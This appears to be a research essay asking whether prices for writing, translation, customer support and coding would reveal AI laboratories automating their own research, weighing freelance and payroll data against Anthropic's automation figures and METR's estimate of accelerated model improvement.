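Investors can weaken the link further. Cunningham and colleagues note that most laboratory budgets have been funded more by investors expecting future profits than by current sales. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, but its computing costs exceeded its revenue throughout. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and are also among its largest shareholders, so some of the money for chips comes from the companies that provide them.

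Customers have since become much more important. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's computing costs fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later. Its commitments have grown, however, and by November 2026 it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

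Even without selling anything, Anthropic could probably afford to put research ahead of customers for a year, though not for ten. It held $131.8 billion at the end of September. Its share sale then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and a private placement added $26 billion. The total of about $239 billion is more than three times its bill for the next twelve months, but only about a quarter of the whole bill. A year could be long enough for the kind of takeoff that Davidson and Houlden simulated.

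It is less clear whether the company would want to give its chips to research instead of customers. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. That is a strong reason to give the chips to research, but also a reason to keep customers, because a company that expects the race to last several years needs their money.

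### What would decide between the two effects

The most useful evidence would be monthly counts of the chips a laboratory devotes to serving customers, to training, and to AI systems doing research. If fewer chips served customers while more ran AI systems doing research, the laboratory would be withdrawing AI from the market to use in its own research. Growth figures without a starting level are much less useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note. The share would have reached 1% if it began at 0.01%, and 50% if it began at 0.5%.

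After a large delivery of chips, outsiders could partly tell whether an AI company is using them for customers or for research. Anthropic has a contract for Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Tom's Hardware reports is due in December 2026. Three months at that rate would cost more than all the computing power Anthropic used in the first half of the year. If most of the new capacity goes to customers, they should see looser usage limits or lower prices. If limits stay tight and prices stay up, the chips have probably gone to research, although a surge in demand could have the same effect.

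It would also help to know whether investors reward research results or sales. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how a laboratory's cost of raising money changes when its models improve. A laboratory that could raise money cheaply on the strength of unreleased research results would have less need to sell its models. If investors responded mainly to sales, it would have to keep selling capable models even as its research accelerated.

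Human pay could provide a separate check. Holding chips back for research should protect the pay of people whose work would take an AI many hours of computing, such as long software projects, but do almost nothing for people who translate short texts. If rates for both kinds of work fell together, a chip shortage would not have been keeping them up.

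## What have the prices of writing, translation, support and coding done so far?

No single index covers the prices of writing, translation, customer support and coding. Most researchers have counted jobs or workers instead, because marketplaces and payroll companies record those more readily than the price of a piece of work. A fall in orders doesn't show how far prices fell, since people who can easily move to other work will mostly do so rather than accept lower rates.

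### Writing

Freelance marketplaces provided the first evidence because each job is a new contract and clients can quickly change what they buy. In a 2024 study described in an article for the Brookings Institution, Hui and colleagues found that after new AI tools appeared in 2022, freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI had 2% fewer contracts and 5% lower earnings. That is about 3% less money per contract, but clients may have ordered smaller jobs instead of paying less for the same work.

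*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two other early studies, which measured demand from clients. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for automatable writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation dropped most for short jobs.

The decline in orders has continued. Writing projects posted on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, more than in any other category, according to an analysis of 2.2 million postings cited in The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) report in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* that postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork postings between early 2023 and early 2025. Over the following year, content writing's share of postings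 fell by almost a third, to about 1.3%.

Content writing also made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled. Many clients may therefore now draft for themselves what they used to buy. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, could not match individual clients to conversations, and they warn that their data can't establish that ChatGPT is replacing paid work.

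Much less is known about what clients pay for writing. The closest thing to a price is a figure in Upwork's 2026 workforce report for a broader category, "generative AI and creative production". Allwork.Space reports that average earnings per contract in that category fell by 13% in a year while the number of new contracts rose by 90%, so total earnings would have risen by about 65%. The fall in earnings per contract may reflect lower prices, smaller jobs or both.

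Spending data have a similar problem, because they can't separate cheaper work from fewer orders. Ramp, a company that manages business spending, found that more than half of the businesses that used freelance marketplaces in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to Mediabistro's *Go Freelance*. The marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85%. The rise in AI spending was more than five times the fall in freelance spending, so businesses must have bought most of that AI for other purposes.

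### Translation

Orders for translation have fallen too. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which writing and translation jobs and active freelancers both fell in number after ChatGPT's release. Jobs fell faster, so more freelancers competed for each one, which should have lowered rates.

Translation postings on Upwork fell 20% in 2025, according to the Financial Express. But postings for legal work, data science, and sales and marketing also fell, by 6–14%, so part of the drop in translation may reflect a decline across the whole marketplace.

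None of these figures gives a rate per word, and they are a poor basis for estimating one. In the earlier model of supply and demand, a 20% fall in work would accompany a fall in rates of 5% if the elasticity of supply were four, or 20% if it were one.

### Pay per hour and pay per job

Even a good series of hourly rates could miss a large fall in what clients pay, because AI can shorten a job while the hourly rate stays the same, as in the earlier example of the translated book. Freelancers in Bangladesh described this kind of pressure on prices in interviews for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). When workers and clients have the same tools, the shorter working time becomes the basis for the price. Thirty interviews can't show how common this is or how far prices have fallen, and the author calls for research on what clients pay.

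Clients can also pay less by hiring workers who charge less. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They built a model to predict how many contracts each worker would win, and measured how much its predictions depended on the worker's posted rate and how much on evidence of skill, such as education, experience and past reviews.

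After ChatGPT's release, evidence of skill became about 7.8% less important in the categories most exposed to AI, compared with an unexposed category. Price became about 1.1% more important, and demand moved towards cheaper workers. If five of a $40 writer's ten clients switch to a $25 writer, the average rate the ten clients pay falls to $32.50, although neither writer has changed their rate. This counts as a lower price only if the cheaper writer, perhaps with AI's help, does equally good work.

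Siddiq and Zhang can't say much about how posted rates have changed, because they collected them in a single snapshot in March 2026. But they argue that rates appear stable over time and differ much more between workers than they change for any one worker.

Project budgets, by contrast, can overstate price increases. Chin and colleagues compared jobs that involve AI with other jobs in the same category and month. The AI-related jobs had fixed budgets about 52% larger, but their posted hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Clients who hired by the hour bought about 41% more hours for AI-related jobs. An index of average budgets would therefore rise as these jobs became more common, even if an hour of work cost the same as before.

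The same comparison casts doubt on Upwork's claim that freelancers doing AI work earn 34% more per hour. Before adjusting for category and month, Chin and colleagues found a gap in posted rates of only about 9%. Posted rates differ from earnings, but much of the 34% premium probably reflects who does AI work and in which fields.

### Customer support

The best figures on customer support are for employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that employment of young customer-service workers has fallen substantially since ChatGPT's release. Employment of older workers in the occupation stayed fairly stable or grew, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. The share of Upwork postings for customer service and technical support rose slightly between early 2025 and early 2026, to about 1.2%.

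Companies also buy support from outsourcing firms, whose prices would be more informative. On a 2025 earnings call, the chief executive of HCLTech, an Indian IT company, said productivity gains in business-process outsourcing (which includes call centres and back-office work) could reach 40–50%, according to TBR's *How Will Advanced AI Impact Pricing, Labor Practices and Client Expectations?*. If output per worker rose by 50% and the firm passed on the whole saving, the labour cost charged to clients for each call would fall by a third.

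That is an executive's forecast, and providers may keep part of the saving. TBR adds that cost-conscious clients are beginning to demand lower prices. The brokerage Kotak expects some of the largest price falls to be in customer-service outsourcing, according to Multibagg AI, a stock-research website. None of these sources gives the price per call, which outsourcing firms and their clients normally keep confidential.

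### Coding and IT outsourcing

On Upwork, demand for programming has shifted from some kinds of work to others. The Financial Express reports that postings for web and mobile development fell by 13% in 2025, and those for IT and networking by 27%. But Chin and colleagues report that between early 2025 and early 2026, mobile development's share of all postings rose by 2.3 percentage points and software testing's also rose, while web development's fell by 2.0. These figures don't include rates, so they don't show whether prices changed.

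Reports of actual price cuts are most common in IT outsourcing. Clients of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, Wipro, HCLTech and Cognizant are demanding steep cuts, according to Tuoi Tre News' *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (2026). The firms increasingly tie their fees to results instead of hours worked, and executives say the firms have lost some work entirely because clients now do it themselves with AI.

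Industry analysts give similar accounts. Kotak uses the term "AI-deflation" for productivity gains that firms pass on to clients, and finds that pricing pressure appears when contracts come up for renewal, according to Punjab Kesari's *AI-driven pricing pressure, cost cuts reshape India IT outlook* (2026). HFS Research quotes an industry observer who says some clients reopen contracts midway because they think the cost of the work has fallen much faster than the contract allowed for.

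The size of these cuts is hard to work out from company accounts. Suppose a client pays a provider $10 million a year to maintain 100 software applications. At renewal, the provider could charge $8 million for the same work, or keep the price at $10 million and maintain 125 applications. The price per application falls by 20% either way, but only the first agreement reduces the provider's revenue. New Kerala's *Indian IT Services Growth Stays Range-Bound at 3% Amid AI Deflation Pressures* describes both kinds of agreement and notes that the mix is unclear.

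Observers also disagree about the size of new contracts. A Gartner analyst told The Week (2026) that clients now prefer small projects to very large deals, but New Kerala reports that TCS has returned to very large deals.

The explanations, like the numbers, may be unreliable. In a review of the labour research, Brookings warns that companies have an incentive to credit AI for decisions they made for other reasons. Clients do too, because threatening to replace a provider with AI is useful in a negotiation even if the AI isn't ready. A real fall in price may therefore reflect what clients believe AI can do rather than what it can actually do.

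### Young workers in exposed jobs

Jobs, rather than prices, are the most closely studied sign of AI's effect on cognitive work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million American workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", a measure of how much language models could speed up an occupation's tasks.

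Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them.

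Pay hardly responded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that average base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. Because the average would rise if firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid people, they also looked separately at new hires and at people who stayed in the same firm. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure. Pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, but the difference was small compared with the employment gap. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid occupations such as software development.

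The main dispute is over whether AI caused the employment gap. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work can explain the fall in junior hiring. This is plausible, because people can often do exposed jobs from home, and beginners may be harder to train remotely. The table shows how Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate changes when they allow for other differences between occupations. The estimate compares workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

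| Other differences taken into account | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Remote work explains only a small part of the gap in these records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

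Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may be best at what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. We can't tell from the table which interpretation is right.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank and colleagues, 2026) raises another doubt, about timing. In the payroll records, exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic and then fell back. The relative position of young workers in those jobs has dropped by about 30 percentage points since mid-2020, and about 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 or so came after November 2022, and the decline continued long after interest rates had peaked.

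The gap is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations was 2.2 percentage points for 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. In the payroll records, it was 13.2 points over a comparable period. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% is not a national estimate.

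According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but changes in a firm's employment were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI.

Studies of all workers find little disruption. In the payroll records, total employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure remained steady for 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* acknowledges that the Budget Lab's method could miss changes in a few occupations, such as writing and translation.

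### The price of AI itself

The price of AI output is easier to follow than the price of human work, because companies publish what they charge for their models. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with AI benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling.

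Price indexes that follow each model separately fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. These indexes record no change when a company releases a much better model at the same price as its old one, although buyers now get more for their money. Holding capability constant, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% a year. The 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59%, and other reasonable ways of measuring capability give central estimates between 29% and 59%.

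Customers care about the price of a finished task, which depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens the model uses. In a hypothetical example, an old model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 20,000 tokens on a task, so the task costs 20 cents. Its successor costs $6 per million tokens but reasons for longer and uses 50,000, so the task costs 30 cents. The price per token has fallen by 40%, but the price of the task has risen by 50%.

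Nobody can tell from Zhu's data whether the quality-adjusted price per task has risen or fallen. In November 2026, Zhu withdrew the per-task result that the first version of the paper had reported in August. Three versions of the revised index, each covering different months, give annual changes of about +36%, +120% and −38%, and all three are compatible with no change. The main weakness is that the token counts come from one set of measurements in summer 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months too.

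Zhu also cites an Epoch AI study in which Emberson and Roodman estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They track the cheapest way of reaching that level, whereas Zhu's index covers models across the whole market. Zhu's task data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in the Epoch study, so Zhu can't use those data to test the larger figure.

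A fall in the price of AI doesn't necessarily lower the price of human work. A 40% cut in the price of an AI's draft translation of a book would hardly affect the translator who checks it, but she could lose the job if the draft became more accurate.

The price of AI isn't a reliable measure of its progress either. Zhu's main index stopped falling in the first seven months of 2026, yet the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026.

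### Why the price record is so weak

Zhu's results suggest how inaccurate a price index of human services could be if it ignores quality. If a $100 article now includes research and three rounds of editing that would once have cost extra, its quality-adjusted price has fallen even though the fee hasn't changed. If the article is an unchecked AI draft, its quality-adjusted price may have risen. Researchers can use benchmark scores to adjust AI model prices for quality, though imperfectly, while freelancers have reviews and job histories, which describe the person better than the particular piece of work.

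Freelancers on these platforms also differ from most workers. They take short contracts, compete with others around the world and can lose a client suddenly, so their prices may react sooner and more strongly than a salaried employee's pay. Researchers can also miss the people AI affects most. Siddiq and Zhang studied only workers whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so they left out anyone who had closed their account by then.

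Official statistics cover more people but arrive late. The latest American figures on pay by occupation are for May 2025 and exclude the self-employed. Monthly employment figures come sooner but don't show which tasks AI has taken over. The economist Pedro Serodio, quoted in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), points out that national statistical systems weren't designed to track such changes month by month.

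Somebody who watched only these series would have concluded by late 2026 that AI could do a good deal of short writing and translation, and that it gave large companies a strong argument for paying less for IT work. They might also have suspected that it was replacing some beginners in programming and customer support. Because pay and employment held steady for experienced staff, AI would have looked like a tool that still needed a competent person to use it.

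They would also have seen little sign of acceleration. The shortfall in young people's employment reached 15% in the first 32 months after ChatGPT's release, or about half a percentage point a month. It grew slightly more slowly over the next 11 months, by another four points.

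## Did prices register the automation that AI laboratories report?

Over the same months, AI laboratories reported that AI was doing more and more of their research. If prices can reveal research automation, some prices in the market for cognitive work should have changed during 2025 and 2026.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most figures. Those in the table come from its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, except for the last row, which the company released in September.

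| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines merged per engineer per day, relative to 2024 | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Speed-up of a small model's training code | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
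| How often a judge preferred Claude's next research step to the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

Merged code is code added to the company's main codebase. Engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes, so the first row shows who types the code more than who decides what to build. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in lines is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and that human review has become a bottleneck.

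For the third row, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% on the NanoGPT speedrun, where specialists had already removed most of the inefficiency.

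The research-step figures overstate Claude's skill at choosing the next step because they come from 129 moments at which a researcher was about to go off course. Anthropic showed Claude the work up to each of those moments and asked what to do next. When it repeated the test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge, another copy of Claude, preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

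The last row is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, more than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or above by August, and none had reached level 5, where AI works without people.

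Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026 and sorting them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level, so the model was rating its own share of Anthropic's work.

This kind of index can also jump after a small improvement, because it counts the tasks that pass a threshold. If a quarter of the work needed slightly too much guidance in February to qualify as led by Claude, a slightly better model could explain the whole rise. The 26% figure also doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If that work had stopped taking any human time and nothing else had changed, staff could have finished about 1.35 times as much. The actual speed-up could be lower because people still supervise that work,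 or higher because AI also saves them time on the work it doesn't lead.

Supervising AI takes up a growing part of the workday. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents at Anthropic worked more hours than people for the first time in March 2026, and that agents spend about 80% of each session waiting for a person to respond. The share of sessions devoted to setting up and directing other AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

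OpenAI has published less. In September 2026 it announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months earlier it had reported the hundredfold rise in internal coding's share of its research computing. That figure measures how much AI the company uses, not what the AI achieves. The writer Ramez Naam objected in September that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. If he is right, OpenAI could be running far more AI even though the individual systems are no better at research.

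### Has progress itself become faster?

Automating research tasks matters to the feedback loop only if AI then improves faster. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores and its data on computing and staffing, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

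METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This estimate uses Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower number. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may understate their abilities, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

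METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thinks AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

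This seems to conflict with Anthropic's own conclusion in September that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, but the gap is small. If progress is running at 1.9 to 2 times its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 or 1.8 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy.

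METR's figure may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR itself gives two reasons: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. AI progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to research automation. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

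Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. He is no more precise than METR about the size of the effect, saying "it's hard to say exactly how much".

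### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Progress can double without becoming self-sustaining, and Anthropic's staff and chips grew throughout METR's comparison. Cunningham and colleagues used public data to estimate how much each improvement in AI contributes to finding the next one.

They start from an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year. Research effort, meaning staff and computing power combined, has been tripling too, so they infer that 1% more research effort eventually produces about 1% more efficiency. They also estimate, from the relation between training compute and scores on Epoch's index, that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score.

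If efficiency rises by 1%, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. If each extra point adds 15% to research effort, those 0.065 points add about 1%, which raises efficiency by another 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if a point adds more than about 15%, but fades if it adds less, because each round of improvement is then smaller than the last.

For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

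Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how much each point has actually raised output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude lets them produce about four times as much. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, multiplies output by about four. The loop does not yet sustain itself, because that would take a gain of 15% per point.

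The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they could have done without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR has been sceptical of such surveys for some time. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier internal survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from people about their own productivity.

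A lower self-reported gain would put the loop further below the threshold, but other inputs to the calculation are just as uncertain. The table shows the comparison under two alternative assumptions. The first is that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. The second is that staff time makes up only a third of research effort, roughly its share of model development costs in another study they cite. Quadrupling what staff produce would then raise total research effort by only about 60%.

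| Assumptions | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Staff time is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Both changes | 7% | 3% |

In the second row, the loop already sustains itself, so the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to settle the question. Two of the paper's authors make the same point in their note for METR, calling the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

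The value of a point may also be rising. In October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, three times the figure in the March poll. If that model scores less than about eight points above Mythos Preview, the two polls together imply a gain of more than 15% per point. But METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought, and a faster engineer doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

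The evidence for automation is stronger than the evidence for a self-sustaining loop. AI does far more of the work at Anthropic than it did in early 2025, and the company's models are probably improving faster as a result. These changes are enough to test whether prices respond to research automation.

### The two records side by side

| Period | Inside the laboratories | In the market |
|---|---|---|
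| 2025 | Claude Code appears; Claude writes a growing share of Anthropic's code | Orders for writing and translation fall on Upwork; what happened to rates is unclear |
| January to June 2026 | Claude's share of merged code passes 80%; agents' working hours at Anthropic overtake people's | Young people's employment in exposed jobs slips further; pay barely responds; AI's quality-adjusted price per token stops falling |
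| July to October 2026 | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D; OpenAI announces its research intern; METR finds a doubled pace of improvement | Hardly any data yet on what people charge |

None of the series on human pay or prices began to fall when automation in the laboratories picked up. IT outsourcing comes closest to a match, as clients demanded lower prices throughout 2026 because AI had made coding cheaper. The timing fits, and so does the skill, since coding is the part of AI research that laboratories have automated most.

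But those prices could have come under pressure without any research automation. If Anthropic had sold Claude Code to the public and forbidden its own researchers to use it, outsourcing clients would have had the same agents and the same argument for a discount, while the automation of Anthropic's research would have stayed near zero. The price cuts and the automated research both follow from better coding agents, so the cuts are evidence that such agents exist. They don't show whether a laboratory has also used them in its own research.

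The employment gap fits less well. It opened in 2022, long before Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code, and widened slightly more slowly in the year when automation rose fastest. Junior technical hiring at Anthropic has also dropped, from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today. A laboratory that automates research may need fewer beginners, as other employers of programmers seem to. This evidence again concerns hiring and doesn't show what happened to pay.

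Prices on the supply side of AI look more suggestive. Zhu's quality-adjusted price per token has paused. In the spring, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing power might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips. Laboratories that ran more AI for their own research would push both prices up, but so would greater demand from ordinary customers, and Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year. Todd thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much.

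### Why prices might have missed it

One explanation is that the price data stop too early. The share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% between February and August 2026. The payroll records run to June and cover about four months of that rise, while the freelance contracts run to March and cover about one. The latest official pay figures by occupation are for May 2025, before the rise began.

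Contracts also delay price changes. Suppose outsourcing contracts last three years and expire evenly over time, and every client wins a 20% cut at renewal. A sixth of the contracts come up for renewal in any six months, so the average price falls by a little over 3% in that time. An analyst could easily attribute that to exchange rates or a weak year for IT spending.

Buyers also had no access to the models behind much of the measured acceleration. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. A translation agency can't cut its rates by using a model it has never had access to, so prices would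 lag behind laboratory progress even if every customer adopted new models on the day of release.

The automated research itself is never sold on a market either. In one project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored attempts by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

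That works out at $22.50 per agent-hour, compared with the $150 an hour that METR assumed for a person in its speedrun study. On this one well-defined problem, an hour of research labour had become much cheaper. No price index could have recorded this drop, because Anthropic was both buyer and seller.

Prices may also not have moved because research skills don't transfer to other work. Anthropic provides some evidence against this. According to Business Today, its lawyers now process more contracts, its accounts staff more invoices, and its salespeople close more deals. These are ordinary business tasks, done by people who have easy access to AI and are strongly encouraged to use it. If the gains are real, the main obstacle elsewhere may be slow adoption. But Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, so it would have had more contracts and invoices to process anyway, and the higher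 output doesn't show that AI did the extra work.

### What the silence can establish

If AI can take over a quarter of the research work at a leading laboratory without visibly changing what people outside it charge, then steady prices are poor evidence that research is not being automated. The events of 2026 support this conclusion, at least over a few months. They offer less support for the idea that prices would never respond, because most of the relevant data have yet to appear.

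These results are an even weaker guide to how prices would behave in a software-only takeoff. At Anthropic, people still set the direction, supervised the agents and reviewed the code, and AI led none of the work on its own. Prices might miss this partial automation but react strongly to a research loop that ran without people, particularly if the resulting models reached customers, or they might miss both. Data from a year in which the loop may not have sustained itself can't distinguish between these possibilities.

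A better test of the narrower question will soon be possible. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic intends to keep publishing its automation measures and to let outside evaluators monitor them. With several more measurements, researchers could check whether the price of a fixed piece of work, such as translating a thousand words or making a standard software repair, falls some months after measured automation rises. They would also need to compare prices with the release dates of new models. If prices move only after releases, they reflect what customers can buy rather than how much research the laboratory has automated.

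## Which prices would respond to an AI research loop, and how much would each prove?

A fall in the price of translation is good evidence of an AI research loop only if it is much more likely with the loop than without it. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of one means that the observation is not evidence either way, even if the fall in price is large.

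The hypothesis also has to specify a loop strong enough to sustain itself, because a weak loop already exists.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a loop is under way. If it is, broad prices for cognitive services have a 60% chance of falling over the next year. If it isn't, they still have a 50% chance of falling, because companies will keep adopting ordinary commercial AI. The table shows what these invented numbers imply for 1,000 cases.

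| | Loop | No loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices fall | 60 | 450 | 510 |
| Prices don't fall | 40 | 450 | 490 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A year of watching prices moves the estimated chance of a loop by about two percentage points, from 10% to about 12% (60/510) if prices fall, or to about 8% (40/490) if they don't.

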